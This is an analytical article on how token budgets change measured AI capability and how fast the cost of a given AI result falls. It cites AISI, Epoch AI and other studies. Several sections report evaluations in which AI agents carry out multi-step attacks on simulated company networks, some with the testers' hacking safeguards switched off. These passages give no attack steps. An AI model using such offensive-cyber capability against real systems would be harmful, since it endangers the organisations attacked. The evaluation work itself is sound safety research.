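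The FrontierMath figure needs the most caution because it is based on the 12 public problems, which newer models may have seen in training. With so few problems, a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. The plateau test is also sensitive to single successes on this benchmark. Each model has 60 runs in each feedback condition, so one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, which the test converts into 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget.

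Most runs ended before using up their token budget. Without feedback, over 90% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating its answer. On TerminalBench, 34.5% exhausted the budget. On HealthBench, all runs without feedback ended in repetition, so the flat curve shows that these models soon ran out of new answers in this scaffold. It is still unknown whether a better scaffold could make good use of 10 million tokens on a medical question. McFadyen and colleagues describe their gains in general as a conservative lower bound.

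### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can beat an older one in several ways. McFadyen and colleagues separated three.

- Reach is the share of tasks the model can solve in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within the model's reach.
- Efficiency is how few output tokens a successful run needs on those tasks.

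Reach and reliability together would clarify the ambiguous 5% success rate. If the model has a 5% chance of solving each task, reach grows with the number of runs and reliability is low. If it always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest, reach stays at 5% and reliability is 100%.

The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model tested to the newest, for a task of average difficulty. It leaves out the second cybersecurity test, which has only one task. The efficiency column gives percentages converted from the study's logarithms.

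| Benchmark | Reach, percentage points | Reliability, percentage points | Tokens per solution, newest as a share of oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Cybersecurity challenges | +49 | +22 | 25% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | 51% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 81% |

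McFadyen and colleagues conclude that most of the progress came from greater reach and reliability. Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity challenges, reach and reliability improved more on harder tasks.

The efficiency gains were still substantial where they occurred. On the cybersecurity challenges, the newest model needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest. Part of that difference might reflect which tasks each model could solve, but on the tasks every model solved, the newest still needed only about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

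Higher reliability also saves money, but the efficiency figures exclude this saving because they cover only the tokens used in successful runs. Suppose a model's success rate on a task rises from 20% to 80%. A user who can recognise a correct answer will then need 1.25 attempts on average instead of five. If the price of an attempt stays the same, the cost per success (total spending divided by the number of successes) falls by three quarters.

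Newer models also tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity challenges, their performance then rose more steeply with spending, which means a larger b in the logarithmic model. So on these benchmarks, a new model can do better than its predecessor at every budget while the gap between the results ordinary users get and the best demonstrated result still widens.

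### Why checkable tasks gain most

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra budget helps when a task lets the model use it productively. On a programming task the model can run its code to find errors, and on a mathematics problem it can test a guess on small cases. The models had no tools on HealthBench, and thinking longer about a medical conversation doesn't supply a missing fact or show whether the advice was good.

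The benefit of extra test-time compute also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, Charlie Snell (2026) compares extra test-time compute with a model about 14 times larger, using Google's older PaLM 2 models. The extra compute was often the better choice on easier questions, while the larger model did better on the hardest ones. A likely reason is that checking and choosing among answers can't help much when a model almost never produces a good one.

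Even a model that produces the right answer may not be able to pick it out. If a model answers a question correctly in 30% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in 40%, there is a better than 99.9% chance that 20 attempts will include the correct answer. But the most common answer will usually be the wrong one, and extra attempts make that more likely. A program that could check the answers would find the correct one as soon as it appeared.

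Bay and Yearick measured this gap in data from 256 attempts by a very small Meta Llama model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. At least one attempt gave the correct answer for 88% of the problems, but the correct answer was selected by voting for only 45%, and this figure had almost stopped improving by 64 attempts. The gap was smaller for stronger models on easier problems. On school mathematics, a larger Llama model produced a correct answer at least once for almost every problem, and the correct answer was selected by voting for 97%.

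Tasks with checkable answers gain most from repeated attempts. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so one success in a thousand attempts is enough. Software tests work almost as well, although a program can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be wrong. Legal opinions and business plans usually have no such check, so someone has to read the attempts and judge them.

The main limit on applying McFadyen and colleagues' results to ordinary use is the feedback telling models whether their answers were right, which real users may be unable to give. Feedback had the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with it and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The study found no clear effect of feedback on eventual success on HealthBench, FrontierMath or TerminalBench, perhaps because models can test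 much of their work on the last two themselves.

Even the runs without feedback had some outside help, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission in the run was correct. A user would normally have to rely on one answer. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro. A small pilot suggested that having another model choose among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

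### One long run or several short ones

A fixed token budget allows one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the full budget, splitting raised the average success rate by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench. It added 6 points on TerminalBench and only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where an attempt needs many tokens before it makes progress.

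The HealthBench figure is probably too high. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, graded the answers. In a check against stronger graders, its scores were well above theirs on 17% of submissions and well below on 18%. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out. That would be true of a simple average, but taking the best of ten answers favours those the grader overrated. The result on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, since the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

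Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. *Infrathon* (2026) found that long runs also tended to do better when agents had to make AI software run faster. It gave two models the same total computing time on six tasks, either in one run or split across two or four. The long run did better in nine of the 12 comparisons, six with GPT-6 Astra's family and three with Claude. It won all four comparisons on complete systems, but on small, self-contained routines the best of four short runs did slightly better.

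## What a low-budget test misses

When a model fails a test, it is tempting to conclude that it can't do the task. The full argument has a second step that people usually leave out:

1. The model failed the task in the test.
2. If the model could do the task, it would have succeeded within the test's budget.
3. Therefore the model can't do the task.

Step 2 is plausible if the model's capability curve levelled off well before the budget ran out. If the curve was still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The invented model from earlier sections solves 20% of its tasks at $1 each and 50% at $100. A tester who allows $1 per task records 80 failures in every 100 tasks, but the model would have solved 30 of those 80 at $100 each.

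### Cybersecurity tests with larger budgets

Testers cap budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable. For a long time the caps did little harm, because agents soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that this began to change with the November 2025 models.

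AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Each organisation tested models from November 2025 and earlier on some of its own unpublished tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps by the agent. AISI used context compaction, and Irregular used a similar method.

The recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times those that testers typically allow. Each doubling of AISI's token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have judged the models unable to solve those tasks. Larger budgets also helped older models, but they helped newer ones more.

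The individual runs were cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averaged under $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. A thorough test is expensive mainly because it needs many runs. At $10 per run, making ten attempts at each of 100 tasks costs $10,000 per model.

The 8% figure is approximate. AISI made enough attempts to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to measure success rates precisely. A task solved late in one run might have been solved early in another. AISI also couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffold.

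### Longer tasks need more tokens

A cap does not affect all tasks equally. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an analysis from mid-2026, researchers looked up the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's cybersecurity tasks. They then compared those numbers with the time a skilled person needs. The relationship is roughly a power law:

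tokens needed = c × (human hours)^β

Here c is the number of tokens for a one-hour task, and β ranged from about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if β is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if β is 0.7.

The table shows the longest task that fits under various caps, assuming for illustration that a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens.

| Cap, tokens | Longest task if β = 1 | Longest task if β = 0.7 |
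|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 10 million | 10 hours | 27 hours |
| 50 million | 50 hours | 267 hours |

A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, while short ones still get a full attempt. The model then seems unable to sustain long work, when it may only have run out of tokens.

The power law describes an average, and individual tasks can be far from it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's suite on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. AISI expects each of those tasks to take an expert at least eight hours. The exponent is also uncertain because the data include only tasks that some agent solved. They exclude any task that needs more tokens than testers have allowed, so the true relationship could be steeper.

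AISI also gives rounded examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These rise faster than the fitted exponent implies. If a one-minute task needs 10,000 tokens, an exponent of 1 implies only 24 million for a 40-hour week. The examples are better treated as rough orders of magnitude than used to set a budget.

### Time horizons at two budgets

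If a token cap cuts off the longest tasks, it should shorten a model's measured time horizon. AISI checked this on its cybersecurity tasks, using time horizons at an 80% success rate and counting a run as a failure if the agent did not succeed within the token budget. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent, unnamed model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

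The budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. Among models from the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February 2026 AISI estimated, at the smaller budget, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about sixfold per year. A 60% steeper trend means 60% more doublings in the same time, so horizons would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold per year. AISI fitted the two trends over different periods, so the 17-fold figure only illustrates how much the choice of budget can matter.

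AISI still uses the 2.5 million cap for its regular tracking, although it acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. The cap lets AISI compare new models with old ones. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

The 14-hour figure calls for caution because it is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The 2-hour figure is also puzzling, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of those six tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. That is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of 2 hours unless the best models were failing many shorter tasks. The direction of the effect is clear, since a run that succeeds within 2.5 million tokens also counts as a success at 50 million, but its size is much less certain.

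AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an agent has to attack without help. The full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours, up from 14 in the original paper.

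*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. If Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, its average rose to about 15.6 steps. No run finished the attack, and the best reached step 22.

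AISI reports that newer models have completed all 32 steps with up to 100 million tokens. A later version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. But no model in AISI's tests has done so with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

Suppose a tester had scored The Last Ones as pass or fail at budgets of 1, 5 and 25 million tokens. Every model would have scored zero at all three, and the tester might reasonably have concluded that more tokens would not help. Counting completed steps avoids this mistake, because the average number of steps rose with each increase in budget. When a long task gives no partial credit, scores of zero at several budgets are very weak evidence about whether a larger budget would help.

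A flat curve can have opposite causes, even when the tester counts completed steps. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off before 100 million tokens on this range. Sonnet probably did so because it could get no further, and Mythos because it had already completed most of the steps.

### Software tasks

AISI has published two programming results that differ because their comparisons start from different token budgets. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. In the other AISI publication, McFadyen and colleagues found only tiny gains on the same two benchmarks.

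| Benchmark | Budget raised from | Budget raised to | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | About 25% |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million tokens | 30 million tokens | 0.3 points |

Published tests on these benchmarks use very different budgets, from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and from about 0.5 million to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain starting from the top of each range, whereas the 25% figure starts near the bottom. Both results can be right if most of the improvement comes between those two starting points, in which case a test at the low end misses much of the improvement and one at the high end misses very little.

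The same range explains AISI's remark that TerminalBench scores keep improving at ten times the usual public budget. Ten million tokens is about ten times the lowest published budget but only 1.4 times the highest. AISI does not say whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative to the starting score, so the rows can't be compared exactly.

Some software results stop improving as the token budget grows. In a February note on scaffolds, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming scaffold, with 8 million tokens per task. The score had not clearly levelled off by that limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed. This kind of check supports step 2 because it showed that the smaller budget had been enough.

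METR's result was preliminary and covered one model in one scaffold. An agent that stops before reaching its limit can't benefit from a higher one, and METR suggests in the note that agents might do moderately better with prompts that discourage them from giving up early.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports a broader plateau. Longer runs eventually stopped helping the ten leading models it tested on a benchmark of varied agent tasks. Parallel attempts had a different limit, because the models often could not tell which attempt was right. The study left out methods such as context compaction, which AISI relied on for its long runs, so the plateau may partly reflect agents accumulating more text than they can use well.

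MirrorCode shows how much a large budget can reveal on far bigger projects. In this benchmark, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees. The 25 target programs range from small command-line utilities to interpreters for programming languages.

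Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* notes that many software benchmarks stop at around $1 to $10 per task, even when a person would need weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The rebuilt program passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rarely used command. A test with a $10 limit would probably have recorded a failure, because it would have stopped the model after 4% of the $251 was spent.

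One run on a larger MirrorCode task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. That is too long even for the benchmark's own leaderboard, which limits attempts to seven days and 10 billion tokens. Larger budgets did not solve every task. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at launch with 56%, but The Decoder reports that every model failed the most complex tasks.

The target programs are open source, so the models had probably seen the originals in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some others despite signs of memorisation. Memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

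### Comparing two models

A small budget can also hide the difference between two models. With a limit of 100 million tokens, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while AISI reports no completions for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released shortly before. With a limit of 25 million tokens, neither model would have completed it, and GPT-5.5 would have looked no better than GPT-5.4. A budget above 100 million tokens may change the comparison again, because GPT-5.4's average number of steps was still rising at that limit.

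A comparison can mislead even more when the budgets differ. AISI's estimates of 2 and 14 hours for the same frontier differ by a factor of seven. Someone who compared an old model's horizon at 2.5 million tokens with a new model's at 50 million could mistake the effect of the larger budget for a large improvement in the model.

The ranking of models can also change as the token budget grows. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. A tester who stopped early would have placed it alongside Opus 4.6, the stronger of the two Claude models.

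A small token budget can understate every model's capabilities without distorting comparisons between them. On AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at 2.5 million tokens, and still matched it when AISI repeated the test with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks.

The same number of tokens costs far more on some models than on others. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. For the price of one Opus run, a user could buy about 7 billion tokens from DeepSeek. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones when both had the same number of tokens, and AISI's test does not show whether V4-Pro could make use of 7 billion.

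### Models from late 2026

The newest evidence comes from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range so far. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, and unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

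AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result is weak evidence about attacks on real companies, but the costs still show what a budget limit would have done.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. With a limit of $100 per run, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes would have been failures. With a limit of $400, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in at most five of its 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in at least six of its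 12.

A tight spending limit would have made the newer model look more capable, even though both models always succeeded with enough money. On The Last Ones, a tight limit would have hidden a real difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. A small budget can exaggerate or hide a difference between models, depending on whether the weaker one would eventually catch up.

Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI did not vary the budget systematically, so the Zero Energy results don't show where any of the tested models' performance levels off as the budget grows.

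A second comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol has the same problem. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper at equal token prices. A model that needs fewer tokens has an advantage under any fixed limit, so some of Sol's extra failures may have come from running out of budget. Irregular doesn't state the budgets, so readers can't tell how many.

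### Scores that cost too much

A high-budget score can cause the opposite mistake. Someone who reads that frontier models have a 14-hour time horizon on cybersecurity tasks may expect that performance from an agent limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimates that the same models have a 2-hour horizon at that limit, which is the better guide for a user with the smaller budget.

The token budgets behind MirrorCode's leaderboard are far larger than those in ordinary use. At Opus 4.6's price of $85 for 100 million tokens, an attempt that used the full budget of 10 billion would cost about $8,500. The leaderboard covers 30 tasks with three attempts each, so scoring one model could cost up to $765,000, although most attempts probably end well before the limit. A programmer who stops an agent after $10 can't expect the success rate on the leaderboard.

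News reports can mislead readers about cost even when the typical cost is modest. Reports of Zero Energy emphasised GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Someone who budgeted $50 for each attempt would have failed at least half the time.

A large token budget is not always expensive, though. AISI's March tests had a limit of 50 million tokens, more than most testers allowed, but the average run cost about $10. Many people could afford that, so the scores are good evidence of what ordinary users could get from the same models and scaffold.

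## How fast a given capability gets cheaper

To find out how fast a capability gets cheaper, researchers fix a level of performance and look for the cheapest way to reach it at different dates. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on it for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, scored as well for four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold drop. (Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but the date they give is that of the smaller o3-mini.)

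In outline, the measurement has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score.
2. For each model and effort setting, multiply the tokens used on the benchmark by their prices to get the cost of the run.
3. On each date, find the lowest cost among the models that reach the score.
4. Plot those costs on a logarithmic axis and fit a line. The slope gives the rate of decline.

A fall of "10 times a year" means the same result costs a tenth as much after one year and a hundredth as much after two.

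### Why price per token misleads

A model with a higher token price can cost less per task, as GPT-6 Astra did compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. The second step is therefore necessary, even though comparing providers' published token prices would be easier.

In April 2025, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath at high effort. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about threefold, while the number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6. This implies that each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. An index of token prices would therefore have risen over those eight months, even though this result became cheaper to achieve.

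The error can also go the other way. A new reasoning model may cost less per token than its predecessor but use so many more tokens that each answer costs more.

### Estimates for a fixed score

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, March 2025) gives an estimate that many later discussions quote. Across six benchmarks over three years, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and score. For example, the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. The fastest declines had all happened in the previous year, and Epoch AI doubted at the time that they would last. The analysis also used prices per million tokens, so it did not account for reasoning models' longer outputs.

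Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs instead. They combined Epoch AI's records of scores and token counts with old price lists from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted this equation:

log(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)). It stretches both ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% is a larger change than going from 50% to 55%. With the score held constant, β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. If costs are falling, β₂ is negative, and with natural logarithms the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

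The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The table gives the factor by which the cost fell each year. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of the AIME, and SWE-bench Verified consists of repairs to real software. Open models are models anyone can download and run.

| Benchmark | Good-value models | 90% interval | All models | Good-value open models |
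|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 | Too little data |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The software estimate rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes a price rise. They say their figures are much lower than those from March 2025 because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, left out the earliest years of the market, and had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

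The newest estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), which covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023 the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% per quarter. This leaves about 8% of the original price after a year (0.53⁴), a decline of about 13-fold. Roodman and Bye report yearly declines of 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. They consider the figures reasonably representative but warn against reading them as exact.

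The estimates of a 5- to 10-fold decline and a 13-fold decline differ less than they seem to. They cover different benchmarks and periods, and a 13-fold decline is well inside Gundlach and colleagues' interval for mathematics, though slightly outside their interval for GPQA Diamond.

The cost of a given capability also falls more slowly as the capability ages, which a single yearly rate doesn't show. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls 66% per quarter when a model first reaches it, or 75-fold per year. Two years later it falls 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold per year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar spread when they sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score. Costs fell 31-fold per year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The fast early decline accounts for many of the most striking examples, including the 725-fold one, which works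 out to about 80-fold per year.

### Price indices for the whole market

Two economic studies find much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 list prices and a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. A conventional index, which tracks each model's price from month to month, fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's main index instead estimates what a model of constant capability would have cost each month. It fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), so the price per token of a given capability fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

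Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models from different companies. They estimated that the quality-adjusted price of inference fell by about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold.

Both studies found that the decline came from new models. Zhang and colleagues report that developers of closed models changed a version's list price in fewer than 5% of months, so a customer who stays with an old model gets little of the benefit.

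| Study | Period | What it measures | Yearly decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | Three years to March 2025 | Token price at a given score | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of a benchmark run at a given score | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | Lowest cost of a given score | 13 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2024 to 2026 | Quality-adjusted price on a marketplace | 3.3 times |
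| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Token price at a given capability, whole market | 1.7 times |

Estimates of the price decline in 2026 depend heavily on the method. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post, reports that the cost of reaching one level on Artificial Analysis' index fell from $1.22 per task in February to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop. CatalystNeuro tracked the cheapest way to reach a single level that was still new, and counted the number of tokens used as well as their price, while Zhu averaged token prices over models of every quality. Averaging doesn't fully explain the difference, because even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than the studies of fixed scores suggest.

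Zhu also tried to measure the cost per completed task and could not establish a decline. This is weak evidence against the 13-fold figure, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to all the earlier months. The analysis also covered only 14 of the 87 models that mark the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, and Zhu acknowledges that it can't test Epoch AI's result.

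The studies of fixed scores are the better guide for someone waiting for a particular result to become affordable, because that person can pick the cheapest model that achieves it. Zhu's index is more useful for questions such as how to adjust official price statistics.

### The best results get dearer

But Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the best models of the day on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

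The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of running the best model rises, because the best models keep getting better. Suppose running the best model on a benchmark costs $100 this year. Next year, the same score would cost $10 to $20, while running the new best model would cost $300 to $1,800 and produce a higher score.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the progress came with higher spending by measuring how fast scores rose over time, both with and without holding the cost of the run constant. On GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant cut the trend among good-value models by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68 logits per year. Starting from 50%, scores would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second.

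The same adjustment made less difference on the other benchmarks. It reduced the trend by about 15% on the mock AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of inference. (Reinforcement learning does tend to lengthen a model's answers, so this can be only part of the story.)

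The "about half" finding is a correlation, and it depends on which models the sample includes. Among all 138 data points for GPQA Diamond, the adjustment reduced the trend by 39%. It made no difference among the seven models at the very frontier, though that is too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Why prices fall

Gundlach and colleagues split the price decline into the effects of cheaper chips, technical improvements in models and software, and competition on profit margins. For chips, they used an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, which makes inference 1.43 times cheaper each year. They estimated the technical improvements from open models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them because any company can host them. Dividing the price decline of open models by the chip factor leaves the technical part. They then used the faster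 price decline among closed models to estimate the effect of competition.

The table applies this method to the yearly declines given earlier, using all good-value models instead of closed ones. The three factors multiply to give the total.

| Benchmark | Chips | Technical improvements | Competition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.43 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 1.43 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

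The technical factor is close to 3 on both benchmarks, but its 90% intervals run from about 1.5 to 7, and it includes anything else that made open models cheaper. The competition factor is even less certain because it is the ratio of two uncertain estimates.

**Chips.** If better chips alone cut the cost of a result by 30% a year, it would take about 13 years to become 100 times cheaper. The 30% estimate is for general computing, and newer chips may have improved faster at inference, which depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the total capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures include the growth in the number of chips, so they don't directly measure price. But the faster growth in capacity to run agents suggests that chips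 can now run more agents per unit of raw computing capacity.

Providers can now get more tokens from the same chips. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Other methods compress the model's working memory of the text so far, or skip parts of the text that matter little for the next token. Many models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network runs for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the best-value open models at moderate and high cost used this design.

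Once a large model can solve a problem, its developer can use a technique called distillation to train a smaller model to imitate its reasoning. The smaller model does similar work with less computation per token. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures.

**Shorter reasoning.** Developers can also train models to reach an answer in fewer tokens. According to Denain, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. In the FrontierMath example, the entire saving came from using fewer tokens, since each token cost more.

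Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge a premium, which disappears as competitors catch up. This would help explain why prices fall fastest at first. On OpenRouter, Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and that four fifths of the lost share goes to newer models from rival companies. Companies rarely cut the prices of old models, so they seem to respond to competition mostly by releasing new ones.

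Prices can also fall because companies accept losses. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, argued that investors are subsidising AI users and that the decline would look flatter with the losses added back. But if companies always charged, say, half their costs, prices would still fall as fast as costs. For subsidies to explain much of a 13-fold yearly decline, they would have to grow enormously every year. If they ended, prices would jump once and could then resume falling.

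### Does reasoning bring a lasting cost?

Toby Ord has argued that the shift to reasoning models imposes a persistent cost on users, because they pay for the long outputs every time. According to Denain's summary in his February 2026 reply, Ord also argues that reinforcement learning yields little by itself, so developers can't easily use more training to remove this cost.

The claim about reinforcement learning comes from Ord's reading of OpenAI's o1 chart. On that reading, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more inference raised it from 20% to 80%. The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, so matching the effect of 100 times more inference would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning. This number is very sensitive to how the chart is read. If the gains are exactly 60 and 33 points, it falls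 to about 4,300.

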